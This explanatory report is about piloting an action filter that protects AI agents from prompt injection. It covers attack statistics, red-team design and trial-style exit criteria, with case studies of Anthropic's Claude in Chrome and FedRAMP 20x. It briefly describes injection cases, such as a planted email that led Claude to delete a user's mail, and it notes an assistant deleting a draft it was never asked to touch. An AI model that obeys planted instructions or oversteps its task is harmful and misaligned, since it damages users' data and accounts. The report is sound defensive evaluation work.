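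An average can hide the long delays that annoy people. If the filter adds half a second to most actions but ten seconds to one in a hundred, a task of 20 actions has an 18% chance of at least one ten-second delay. Cost can also jump during an attack. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, proposes estimating how much money an attacker could make a system spend over a fixed period. If each check cost a fifth of a cent, an invented price, the filter would cost $4 a day on the document assistant. A planted instruction that made the assistant repeat one action every second for a weekend would add about $350.

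Dehghantanha recommends measuring response times with controlled drills and reporting the slow cases along with the median. The firm might run six drills, including one early on a Sunday. Staff hours are easy to undercount because often only the reviewer's time is scheduled. The firm should also count the hours spent by engineers who correct the rules, the help desk, and employees who finish blocked work by hand.

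Workarounds resemble "cross-over" in medical trials, in which patients assigned to one treatment receive the other, making the two groups harder to tell apart (Avery, Williamson and colleagues, 2017, *Informing efficient randomised controlled trials*). Similarly, when an employee takes a document to a public chatbot, the filter's figures no longer cover that work. Under the rules of one trial comparing injections with surgery for sciatica, oversight committees would examine the reasons and consider stopping the trial if more than half of the injection group went on to have surgery.

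### A month without incidents

Suppose that one in 100,000 of the document assistant's actions is an attack, meaning that the assistant proposes it because of planted instructions. The assistant takes 56,000 actions in 28 days, so the firm should expect 0.56 attacks. The chance of no attacks is e^−0.56, or 57%, so the firm will probably have a month without attacks even if the filter is useless.

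Running the pilot for longer raises the chance of seeing an attack only slowly. Over the full eight weeks, the chance of seeing none is still 33%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the firm would need about 300,000 actions, or 150 days of the assistant's work, and a single attack would still be a poor test of the filter. If attacks are ten times rarer than the firm assumed, the chance of seeing none in a given month is 95%.

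The firm may also miss an attack that does happen. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Microsoft took six or seven weeks to notice the intruders in its email. An equally slow firm could finish most of its pilot believing it had not been attacked.

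### False blocks and rare attacks

With a false-block rate of 0.5%, the filter flags about 280 legitimate actions in the same 28 days. Even if it also catches every attack, fewer than 1 flag in 500 is a real one. The general formula is

share of flags that are attacks = (a × c) ÷ (a × c + (1 − a) × f),

where *a* is the share of actions that are attacks, *c* is the share of attacks that the filter catches, and *f* is the false-block rate. When *a* is tiny, *f* largely determines the answer. Halving the false-block rate would nearly double the share of flags that are attacks, to about 1 in 250, while a better catch rate can't help because the example already assumes a perfect one.

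Almost none of the flags are attacks, but a reviewer who dismisses them all unread will miss any that are. The flags are also worth reading because some show the assistant doing more than it was asked without any attacker involved, as when it deleted an old draft.

Automatic checks for attacks can produce mostly false alarms. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with about 1.09 million web pages that a browser agent had read and that automatic checks had flagged as possible attacks. Three AI models then judged each page twice, and only 5.3% of the pages received at least four of the six votes for containing an instruction meant to redirect the agent. Some of the automatic checks were simple searches for suspicious wording, so a stricter first screen would have raised fewer false alarms.

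Chen and colleagues also tested detectors on equal numbers of attacked and clean pages. The catch rates below are calculated from the accuracy and false-flag rates they report for HTML pages. The last column shows the formula's result for an assumed rate of one attacked page in 1,000.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Clean pages flagged | Flags that would be real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, which the researchers trained for this task | 98% | 1.4% | 1 in 15 |
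| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 80% | 4.0% | 1 in 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 1 in 150 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model | 11% | 1.4% | 1 in 130 |

Llama and BrowseSafe-Guard have almost the same false-flag rate, but Llama's is low because it flags hardly anything. A firm that judged filters by false blocks alone could choose one that catches few attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on pages from the same collection as the test pages, so it may do worse on a firm's own documents.

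#### What the false blocks mean for staff

The same false-block rate creates very different workloads across the firm's three agents. This table uses an assumed rate of 0.5% for each, although the true rates may differ because the agents do different work.

| Agent | False blocks a day | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Document assistant | 10 | 20 minutes of review, and a few people edit their own files |
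| Customer-support agent | 200 | Nearly seven hours of review, and up to 200 customers wait |
| Payments agent | 50 | Two and a half hours of telephone checks, and some suppliers or employees may get their money late |

The review times assume two minutes per flag, or three for payments. Reviewing the support agent's flags would take close to one full-time reviewer. The payments agent's flags would take less time in total, but the firm would have to settle most cases the same day.

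The pilot can measure this rate well. In weeks 3 and 4, with the rules frozen, the filter flagged 147 legitimate actions among 28,000, or between 10 and 11 a day. If the false flags were independent, the 95% range would be about 9 to 12 a day. They probably aren't, since one archive folder caused most of the false alarms in week 1. Even if this clustering doubled the margin of error, the range would be about 7 to 14 a day, still under the agreed limit of 15.

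### Test attacks and the rule of three

Because real attacks are so rare, the firm has its red team make some. Suppose the team tries 120 attacks on the test copy with the filter enforced, and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attack independently has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

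upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* for small medical pilots in which no patient suffers harm. For larger samples it comes very close to 3/n, so statisticians call it the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same rule in drug regulation, where it sets an upper limit on the estimated risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial experienced.

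| Independent attempts, none successful | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 120 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

So 120 failed attacks would be unlikely if the true success rate were above 2.5%, but quite plausible if it were 1%. One success among the 120 would have raised the bound only to 3.9%, so a single failure of the filter need not ruin the pilot. By the same formula, the red team needs 59 attempts without a success to bring the bound down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%. Testing becomes impractical for very rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if the true rate is one in 1,000, a set of 520 tests will find nothing 59% of the time.

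The rule also applies to reading logs. If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen actions that the filter let through and finds nothing wrong, up to 1% of such actions could still be bad, which would be more than 500 over 28 days.

#### Checking that the attacks can succeed at all

If the attacks would have failed without the filter, a clean result shows that the assistant resists them, not that the filter works. Kaur recommends trying a test procedure on a system already known to have the weakness, to see how often the procedure finds it. For the firm, the natural comparison is the same assistant with the filter switched off. If 36 of the 120 attacks succeed without the filter, only those 36 test it, and the upper bound on the share of working attacks it misses rises from 2.5% to about 8%.

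The red team should judge success by what happened to files, messages and money. Chen and colleagues found that some AI models recognise an attack when someone asks them to look for it, but still follow it while working on a task. Dehghantanha warns against letting a system grade itself and suggests scoring attacks from hard evidence, such as changed files and network records. If an AI model has to do the scoring, people should check a sample of perhaps 10% to 20% of its scores.

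AI agents also vary from one run to the next, so an attack that fails once may succeed later. If an attack works 5% of the time, an attacker who sends ten copies has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Dehghantanha therefore prefers to run each case several times and counts it as a success for the attacker if the attack works in any run.

#### Variants of the same attack

The rule of three assumes independent attempts, and red teams rarely produce them. Suppose the 120 attacks consist of 30 scenarios, each worded four ways. One scenario hides an instruction in a contract footnote, and its four versions differ only in how they phrase the instruction. If the filter catches one version, it will probably catch the others.

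Statisticians measure this overlap with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of variants per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If ρ is 0, the firm's 120 attempts are all independent. If ρ is 1, the four variants of each scenario always succeed or fail together, so the effective sample size is only 30.

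The upper bound in that last case is 9.5%, almost four times the original 2.5%. For values of ρ in between, Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. A beta-binomial model suits these values better because it allows the success rate to differ between scenarios. With ρ at 0.5, it gives an upper bound of about 4.7%. The firm won't know ρ after a test with no successes, so it should report both 2.5% and 9.5% and state the assumption behind each.

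Published results often leave this unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response that was scored as harmful. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per response. The firm's red team would do better to spend its time on new scenarios, since 30 more would add more information than 300 rewordings of the ones it has.

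### Attackers who adapt

The formula assumes that attacks are chosen at random and have a fixed chance of success, which is a deeper problem that more scenarios don't solve. A real attacker whose message is blocked can change it and try again, and will keep whatever works.

Attacks can succeed far more often when they are adapted to the target than in a fixed set of tests. A defence called MetaSecAlign let through 2% of attacks in a fixed set, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a 96% success rate once researchers searched for attacks designed to beat it. Chen and colleagues took attacks from real websites that succeeded on a few percent of tasks and used an AI model to revise them after each failure. The revised attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average, and 95% against the weakest agent.

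Even these figures depend on how the defences were tested. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also tested MetaSecAlign, as part of a group of defences against which adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time. The attackers' methods and the test tasks differed, so neither 50% nor 96% is the true rate. The firm should always report such a result with the amount of testing that produced it, such as two testers working for three days with 50 attempts per scenario.

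The firm's real attackers may succeed less often than the researchers did. Chen and colleagues gave their attacking model a detailed account of why each attempt had failed, whereas a criminal who sends a doctored invoice may learn only that no money arrived. But a criminal who obtains the same filter can practise on a private copy, so it would be unwise to rely on attackers' ignorance for long.

When a tester makes 100 adaptive attempts, each based on the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. If ten separate testers each run such a campaign and all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 26%. Wrongly counting the 1,000 attempts as separate trials would give 0.3%.

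A failed campaign can still be strong evidence that a filter is good if skilled attackers usually beat weak filters and seldom beat good ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign succeeds against 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, so one failure cuts the odds that the system is weak by a factor of nine. Those percentages are invented, and a firm could estimate the 90% figure only by having its testers attack filters it knows are weak.

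Fixed attacks are still useful for checking that the filter hasn't got worse after a change to its rules. Dehghantanha suggests rejecting any new version that raises the success rate for any type of attack by more than two percentage points. With 100 attacks of each type, three extra successes are enough for a rejection, and that will sometimes happen by chance. The firm should repeat the test before it rejects a version that may contain a useful correction.

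### Lessons from medical pilot trials

In *CONSORT 2010 statement*, Eldridge, Chan and colleagues (2016) extended a widely used set of reporting standards for medical trials to pilot trials. They say a pilot should test feasibility, such as whether patients agree to take part and complete their questionnaires. They advise against formally testing whether the treatment works, because a pilot usually has too few patients to show it.

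The same division applies to the action filter. In eight weeks, the firm can learn whether the filter receives every action, how often it blocks legitimate work and how many hours it takes to run, but not whether it reduces successful attacks on the firm. A medical pilot prepares for a larger trial that will test the treatment properly, but most firms will never run such a trial of a security control. The firm therefore has to rely more on the red team's results than Eldridge and colleagues would rely on early signs of a treatment's effect, and it has to keep measuring after the pilot.

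#### Setting thresholds before the results arrive

Trial researchers use the term "progression criteria" for what the firm calls exit criteria. In *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design*, Mellor, Albury and colleagues (2023) recommend setting them before the pilot begins, linking them to its objectives and giving a reason for each. Setting the criteria afterwards would let the people who ran the pilot choose thresholds that their results already meet.

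Many trials now use three bands. In a British trial of steroid treatments for sudden hearing loss, the *Protocol for a multicentre randomised controlled trial of STeroid Administration Routes* sets these:

| | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, compared with target | At least 100% | 70% to 99% | Below 70% |
| Patients who keep to their assigned treatment | At least 90% | 70% to 89% | Below 70% |
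| Patients who drop out | Below 5% | 5% to 10% | Above 10% |

The trial continues unchanged only if all three are green. A single red result leads to a discussion with the oversight committee and the funder about whether to go on. According to *Progression criteria in trials with an internal pilot*, an amber band helps because it can prompt repairs where a simple pass mark would end the trial.

Flexibility can also keep trials going that should have stopped. Avery and colleagues describe a study of exercise support in Sheffield that missed its criteria, went ahead with changes, and later closed early because it couldn't recruit and keep enough participants. Another trial, of a device meant to slow obese children's eating, missed every criterion, and the researchers stopped it. In an example from Eldridge and colleagues, researchers wanted at least half of the medical practices they approached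 to join a pilot, but 24% did, and the researchers concluded that they should change their plan. That may have been right, but people who have worked on a project for a year will nearly always prefer this conclusion. Eldridge and colleagues suggest involving someone independent of the team.

A better reason for flexibility is that results vary by chance. *Determining sample size for progression criteria for pragmatic pilot RCTs* (Lewis, Bromley and colleagues, 2021) shows how to choose a sample large enough for the bands. If 50% is unacceptable and 75% is good, about 34 cases are enough to tell them apart with 90% power, meaning that a pilot would pass nine times in ten if the true rate were 75%. Telling 50% from 60% takes 213 cases. A pilot with few cases therefore needs a wide amber band between unacceptable and good.

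Researchers disagree about how to combine the criteria. Lewis and colleagues let the worst result decide, so a single red stops the trial. Mellor and colleagues treat criteria as guidelines and prefer to consider them together, along with any practical remedy. The strict rule makes sense for a security control's coverage and its performance against test attacks, since low staff costs can't make up for a filter that attackers easily avoid. The other measures leave more room for judgement, because the firm can often fix a slow server or a confusing message.

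### Sample exit criteria for the document assistant

Before the pilot, the firm could agree on criteria like these invented examples. They apply to weeks 7 and 8, when the filter is fully enforced, except that the attacks take place on the test copy.

| Measure | Go | Amend | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions checked | At least 99.5%, with no type of action missing | 95% to 99.5%, or one type missing | Below 95% |
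| False blocks per 1,000 actions | Up to 7.5 | 7.5 to 20 | More than 20 |
| Scenarios in which any test attack succeeds, out of 30 | 0 or 1 | 2 to 5 | 6 or more |
| Extra time per task | Up to 5% | 5% to 15% | More than 15% |
| Staff hours a week | Up to 8 | 8 to 16 | More than 16 |
| Slowest of six response drills | Up to 15 minutes | 15 to 60 minutes | More than 60 minutes |
| Blocked users who reported the block and did not work around it, out of 34 | 26 or more | 18 to 25 | 17 or fewer |

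The limit of 7.5 false blocks per 1,000 actions equals the agreed 15 a day at normal activity. Avery and colleagues recommend rates over absolute numbers because trial sites open at unpredictable times. The firm also needs a rate because frustrated staff could use the assistant less, which would lower the daily count without improving the filter. If the true rate were 9 per 1,000, the filter would cause 18 false blocks a day at normal activity. If staff then cut their use by 30%, the count would fall to between 12 and 13 a day, and the filter would seem to pass.

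The limits for test attacks allow some failures because a firm that demanded perfection might never extend any filter. Anthropic's filter for its coding agent, for example, missed 17% of the real actions that went beyond what users wanted. Even one successful attack in 30 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of about 15%. The firm should also run adaptive campaigns, but a pass mark for them would be arbitrary while published results vary so widely. The write-up can describe how each successful campaign worked and which other protection, such as a telephone check on new bank details, would have stopped it.

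The last row uses the sample size from Lewis and colleagues. Someone outside the pilot team should do the interviews, since people may not admit to their own reviewer that they pasted a contract into a chatbot. Cost has no row because the firm knows the price of a check in advance and can set a budget when it approves the pilot.

With seven criteria, a good filter will often miss at least one. If it has a 90% chance of reaching the go band on each, and the results are independent, it has a 48% chance of reaching all seven. The firm should expect to amend something and set aside time for it.

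Suppose six measures reach the go band, but only 21 of the 34 blocked users reported the block. In interviews, most of the others said they didn't know whom to contact. The firm rewrites the message that users see and interviews another 34 people over the next two weeks. Under the earlier assumptions, leaving the payments agent without the filter for those two weeks costs about $2,300 in expected losses if a breach would cost $2 million. That seems worth paying to find out whether staff will cooperate with the filter, but it wouldn't be if the firm kept the same message and only hoped for a better number.

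Mellor and colleagues also separate the question of whether the results support going ahead from the team's decision to do so. The filter might reach the go band on every measure, but the firm might still decide not to extend it because it plans to replace the payments agent in three months. The write-up should then record that the filter passed and give the reason for stopping, so nobody later mistakes the decision for a failed pilot.

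## What two pilots found: a browser agent and US government cloud authorisation

Real pilots are less tidy than the invented firm's. Two of the better documented ones began in 2025, and neither is quite a pilot of a security control. Anthropic made a limited release of an AI agent that works in a web browser, and used it to develop safeguards against prompt injection. The US government tried out a new way of approving cloud services. Its method of proving that a service is secure covers many controls at once.

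### Claude for Chrome in August 2025

Anthropic's browser extension, first called Claude for Chrome and now Claude in Chrome, lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms. It can use sites where the user is already logged in, so it reads text from strangers while it has access to the user's email and accounts. The hypothetical payments agent is in a similar position when it reads invoices.

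Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) describes a pilot that began with 1,000 subscribers to the company's Max plan. Anthropic asked for testers who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It blocked Claude from some high-risk types of site, such as financial services, and advised testers to avoid sites with legal or medical information. By default, users chose which sites Claude could access, and Claude asked before taking actions such as buying something or sharing personal data.

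Anthropic wanted real users because its staff could not reproduce the range of sites people visit, the requests they make, or the forms attacks take in practice. It planned to use examples from the pilot to improve its models and the classifiers that detect suspicious instructions.

Before the launch, it ran 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email claimed that the security team needed messages deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. The safeguards, which included better standing instructions to the model and the blocked sites, reduced the success rate to 11.2%. If the 123 cases were independent, the 95% range would be about 7% to 18%. The true range is probably wider because many cases share a scenario.

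Anthropic also tested four types of browser-specific attack, such as hidden form fields and instructions in a tab's title. Its safeguards cut the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic had developed defences specifically for them, so the 0% mainly shows that it could block attacks it already knew about. The 11.2% rate is probably a better guide to how the extension would have handled an unfamiliar attack.

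### Willison's objection

On the day of the launch, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that 11.2% was "still a catastrophic failure rate". He could not easily see how releasing such an agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. He credited Anthropic with being open about the risks, but thought the approach would probably fail anyway.

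Attackers can try again, which supports his view. If each attempt independently has an 11.2% chance of success, ten attempts have about a 70% chance of at least one success.

Anthropic agreed that the extension was not ready for general release. In the meantime, it relied on user approvals and limited access. It had run all its tests in an autonomous mode, in which Claude asks for approval much less often, so people who kept the default settings were presumably safer than the 11.2% suggests. But it did not publish a figure for how much safer.

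Willison doubted that ordinary users could judge these risks, and later evidence from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, supports him. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is not itself a mistake, but paid testers in a later Anthropic experiment missed most of the planted dangerous commands.

On 16 September 2025, three weeks after the launch, Anthropic expanded the pilot from 1,000 people to 10,000 Max subscribers and let Claude carry out longer tasks. If the new users faced attacks as often as the first group, the attack success rate would have had to fall from 11.2% to about 1.1% to keep the expected number of successful attacks the same.

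### The November 2025 test

On 24 November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers. It based the decision partly on a new test with an automated attacker, which combined known techniques and made 100 attempts in each test environment. This table gives the share of attacks that succeeded among those the model encountered.

| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards from the August launch | Improved safeguards |
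|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Anthropic ran old and new safeguards on the same models against the same attacker, which makes this comparison the project's most informative result. For Sonnet 4, the improved safeguards alone cut the attacker's success rate from 10.7% to 2.0%. Switching to the newer Opus 4.5 with those safeguards cut it only slightly further, to 1.4%. Each figure is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts.

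The table also shows that the original safeguards were much less effective against a different set of attacks. They had cut the success rate by more than half in August, but cut it by only 5% to 22%, depending on the model, against the November attacker. Anyone who had relied on the August result would have badly overestimated the safeguards' effect.

Anthropic warned that even a 1% success rate is a "meaningful risk", but it expanded access again on 18 December, to all its paid plans. Companies could now choose whether to allow the extension and which sites it could visit.

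### The general release in 2026

Anthropic announced the general release on 26 August 2026, exactly a year after the pilot began. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Claude no longer needs a person's approval for every action. Instead, the extension uses the same kind of action filter as Anthropic's coding agent. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves.

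The company had improved its models so much that the original test was no longer useful. No attack in it succeeded against three newer models, even with the extra safeguards switched off, so Anthropic retired it. Professional red-teamers supplied stronger attacks for a replacement, with these results:

| Model and safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, no extra safeguards | 17.6% |
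| Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Opus 5, no extra safeguards | 3.8% |
| Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5, with all current safeguards | 0% |
| Fable 5, with all current safeguards | 0.3% |

The November safeguards included probes, which scan a page or email for planted instructions before Claude acts on it. In that month's test, safeguards cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 by more than 80%, from 8.0% to 1.4%. Against the stronger attacks, the best safeguards of that time cut it by only 5%. For the second time, safeguards that had done well against one set of attacks did poorly against the next. People had been using Opus 4.5 with an apparent attack success rate of 1.4%, but an attacker with better methods might have succeeded 12 times as often.

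#### What caused the improvement

The success rates of 11.2% and zero come from different tests of different models with different safeguards, so the difference can't be attributed to the pilot. Anthropic also changed how long the models reason before acting and replaced the AI model that judged whether an attack had succeeded. With the new judging process, which includes manual checks, fewer failed attacks are wrongly counted as successes. The published rates cover only attacks that Claude encountered, and it doesn't always open the page or message that contains an attack.

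Comparisons within the 2026 test are fairer. Without extra safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5, so better models account for much of the gain. The current safeguards stopped the remaining attacks on Opus 5. The announcement gives no result for Opus 4.5 with the current safeguards, so it doesn't show how well they protect a weaker model. It also omits the number of attempts behind the zero success rates, so readers can't use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the true rate.

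The pilot's own contribution is harder to identify. Anthropic trains its models on attacks collected from its automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. It doesn't say how many came from each source, or how many it would have found without the pilot. The company could have measured the pilot's effect by training one classifier with the attacks found through real use and another without them, then testing both on new attacks. The evidence shows that the product became much more resistant to known attacks during the year, but not how much of that improvement the pilot caused.

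The tests also concentrated on planted instructions, which are only one way to attack a browser agent. In March, The Hacker News (2026) reported that outside researchers had found a flaw in the extension that could let a website give Claude instructions as if they came from the user. Such a flaw could also undermine an action filter, because the filter would compare Claude's actions with a forged request. Willison (2026) remains sceptical about the new approach, writing in a note on breaking the coding agent's version of the filter that Anthropic was putting "a great deal of faith" in it.

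#### Attacks on real users

The pilot was meant to show how attacks appear in practice, but Anthropic's announcements of the launch, the November expansion and the general release don't report how many attacks users faced, how many succeeded or how often the safeguards interrupted legitimate browsing. Anthropic must have some of this information, because it lists real-world monitoring as a source of attacks. SOCRadar's *ShadowPrompt* (2026) reported no confirmed use of the flaw in the extension against real users as of March.

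Without a count, readers can't tell how much danger the published success rates represented. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent reads 100 pages a day and 11.2% of attacks succeed. If one page in 100,000 contains an attack, one succeeds about every 24 years. If one page in 1,000 does, one succeeds about every three months. Willison's word "catastrophic" might be too strong in the first case and fair in the second.

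### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP is the US government programme that checks the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. FedRAMP (2025) wrote that it was "operating in crisis" in late 2024. Approval was taking more than a year, sometimes nearly two, and only a little more than 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. The White House had issued a memorandum telling the programme to modernise, and in March 2025 FedRAMP announced a new approach called 20x.

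Under the older process, known as Rev5, providers mostly describe their security in writing and assessors examine them once a year. The new process uses Key Security Indicators, which are measurable signs that a service has the security capabilities it needs. Providers write software that checks them automatically and keeps the results up to date. For example, instead of writing that all its administrators use multifactor authentication, a provider could show the result of a daily check of every administrator's account.

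FedRAMP was piloting a way of proving security. A service could have the same controls under both processes, and the pilot would show only whether the new evidence was practical to produce and good enough to rely on.

#### Phase 1: low-impact services

FedRAMP started with services at the low-impact level, where a breach would do limited harm. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 (Archive)*, successful services would receive a 12-month authorisation and priority for the moderate level in the next phase. They also didn't need the government agency sponsor that services normally required.

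By the end of May, FedRAMP (2025) had heard from more than 30 providers that planned to take part, and eight had published draft submissions. In June, after a discussion with participants, FedRAMP (2025) announced, "It works," although it had received only four complete submissions and had not yet authorised any. The next month, FedRAMP (2025) authorised its first four services, from Flock Safety, InfusionPoints, Meridian Knowledge Solutions and Vanta. None of them had waited more than about two months.

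Most other participants waited longer. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* counts 26 complete submissions by the August deadline, but staff had reviewed only 13 by the end of September. The federal government then shut down until mid-November, and FedRAMP could not meet providers to continue the reviews. By then, the other 13 had waited at least three months. *FedRAMP 20x Pilot*, by the compliance company Knox Systems, puts the Phase 1 total at 12 authorisations.

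The pilot revealed problems that FedRAMP could fix. With few rules about format, some submissions were excellent and others were "terribly confusing". Assessors who were used to checking controls one at a time needed a different method, and providers had to involve their engineers far more than before. Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, told MeriTalk that the programme had received more submissions than its staff could handle, and that too many were not good enough.

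#### Phase 2: moderate-impact services

FedRAMP originally planned to review every Phase 1 submission and open the low-impact route to all providers before starting the moderate-impact pilot. It changed the order in August 2025 because most authorised services are at the moderate level and people kept asking about it (FedRAMP, 2025). Phase 2 began on 18 November with half of the Phase 1 submissions still unreviewed. If the clearer submissions were also quicker to review, FedRAMP drew its first lessons mostly from the better ones.

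This time FedRAMP limited participation to providers that had passed Phase 1, offered an AI service the government had prioritised, or sold certain tools that help others manage security and compliance. Providers also had to present their plans in advance. FedRAMP chose Confluent, Meridian and Paramify for the first group, all of which already had low-impact pilot authorisations (FedRAMP, 2025). It revised the indicators using what it had learned in Phase 1, and added requirements for continuous checks, finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and sharing security data with agencies.

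FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions by the end of March 2026, authorised the first group on 6 March and authorised six more providers by 27 April (FedRAMP, 2026). It mainly concluded that the indicators adapt easily to higher levels of security. That may be true, but the participants were unusually well prepared. Several had already succeeded at the lower level, and some sell software for this kind of work, which also gave them a commercial interest in the new process. An ordinary provider might find the moderate level much harder.

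Assessors liked working closely with FedRAMP but were unsure how deeply to test and how much to cover, according to the section headed "Vibes". This is a serious gap in the method, because two services could receive the same authorisation after very different amounts of testing. FedRAMP concluded that assessors needed more guidance.

#### AI services in the pilot

FedRAMP gave some AI services priority because the White House budget office expected agencies to adopt them quickly. FedRAMP put OpenAI's ChatGPT on its priority list in September 2025, and by December three AI services had met the criteria. An independent company would normally assess such services, but FedRAMP planned to assess these itself for the first time. That probably saved time, but it meant FedRAMP was judging the evidence as well as writing the new rules and deciding on authorisations.

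The authorisation indicators cover the security of cloud services in general, such as how a provider controls access, so an authorisation for ChatGPT is not in itself evidence that the model resists prompt injection. An agency that wants to connect ChatGPT to its email would need to test that separately.

#### From pilot to standard process

FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (June 2026) announced that 20x was "no longer just a pilot" and published a single set of rules for it. By then, the programme had replaced its impact levels with classes. It opened applications for Class A, a new entry level, on 3 August, and for Classes B and C on 31 August. It will stop taking new applications under the old process on 11 June 2027. When it set that date, no service had earned a full certification under the final rules.

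The first for Class C went to the AI search company Perplexity, as Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported on 3 November. Her figures give this picture of the new process:

| Class | Closest old level | Pilot certifications | Full certifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | 7 |
| B | Low | 12, including Google's Gemini for Government | None |
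| C | Moderate | About 14, including ChatGPT | 1 (Perplexity) |
| D | High | None | None |

Nearly 100 more products had begun the process, including some from Anthropic. In October, FedRAMP started labelling pilot certifications separately in its public list, so that agencies can tell which services have met the final rules. That month it also published draft requirements for a Class D pilot, continuing its move from lower to higher stakes.

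FedRAMP has shown that providers can produce the new kind of evidence and that its staff can review it, but it has published much less on whether the evidence is better. In its accounts of the two phases, it says that the indicators improve security but doesn't compare the weaknesses that assessors found under each process. It could have tested this by having separate teams assess the same services under both processes. FedRAMP also says that agencies already use the pilot services widely, but admits that it lacks the data to show this.

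Even the gain in speed has more than one possible cause. By December 2025, FedRAMP was also finishing its own reviews of agencies' Rev5 packages in less than its 30-day target. Some of the old delay evidently came from how the programme was run, and FedRAMP could reduce that delay without a new kind of evidence.

### How the two pilots compare

| | Claude for Chrome | FedRAMP 20x |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,000 subscribers without sensitive setups, then 10,000 | Any provider at the low level, then a selected group at the moderate level |
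| Condition for expanding | Attack success rates "much closer to zero" | Broad goals, such as showing that the method is feasible |
| Main results published | Attack success rates in the company's own tests | Submissions, authorisations and lessons learned |
| Important gap | Attacks on real users, and false blocks | Weaknesses found under the old and new processes |
| Who decided to expand | Anthropic, which sells the product | FedRAMP, which had orders to modernise |

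Anthropic chose its participants to limit harm, and FedRAMP chose its second group to save its reviewers' time. Both choices are reasonable, but they make the results look better than they would in wider use. Anthropic asked people with sensitive accounts to stay out, and they may be the people attackers most want to reach. FedRAMP did begin with an open phase, so it saw the confusing submissions it would have missed with a selected group.

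Neither organisation published what result would have made it stop. Anthropic's "much closer to zero" could mean 5% or 0.1%, and the company expanded to 10,000 users within three weeks. FedRAMP did plan to review all the low-impact submissions before going further, which was a clear condition, but dropped it when demand for the moderate level grew. It explained the change publicly, which is better than making it silently, but a firm that treated its exit criteria this way could justify almost any expansion.

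Both organisations published unflattering results. Anthropic reported the 11.2% figure, and later the 16.7% for safeguards it had relied on in November. FedRAMP admitted that it had reviewed only half the submissions in time. This makes their other figures more believable, although Anthropic was assessing its own product and FedRAMP its own reform.

Neither pilot was probably ever going to end in cancellation. Anthropic considered browser agents "inevitable" and was competing with other companies building them, and FedRAMP had a policy to carry out. The pilots could mainly change how and when the wider rollouts happened, so reading either one as proof that the idea passed a neutral test would give it too much weight.

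FedRAMP took less risk with security during its pilot than Anthropic did. The old process stayed open throughout, so agencies could keep using services that had passed it. The low-impact pilot authorisations lasted only 12 months, so they would run out if the new evidence proved unreliable. Anthropic could switch off its extension or withdraw a feature, but neither would reverse the damage if Claude had already deleted an email or forwarded one to an attacker.

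## What a successful pilot does not show about critical systems

If the filter reaches the go band on every measure, the executive can conclude that it will also work on the payments agent only if that agent resembles the document assistant in everything that affects how well the filter works. People often assume this resemblance without stating it, and no amount of data from the document assistant can establish it.

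### The premise behind "it will work there too"

The premise covers at least five conditions for the invented firm. The hourly figures assume that each agent does its daily work in eight hours.

| Condition | Document assistant in the pilot | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Staff who can edit a file themselves if the filter blocks the assistant | Accountants with deadlines and no quick substitute |
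| Load | About 250 actions an hour | About 1,250 an hour, and 1,700 on paydays |
| Integrations | File storage and search | The bank, supplier records and payroll |
| Attackers | Few, with little to gain | Criminals who want money |
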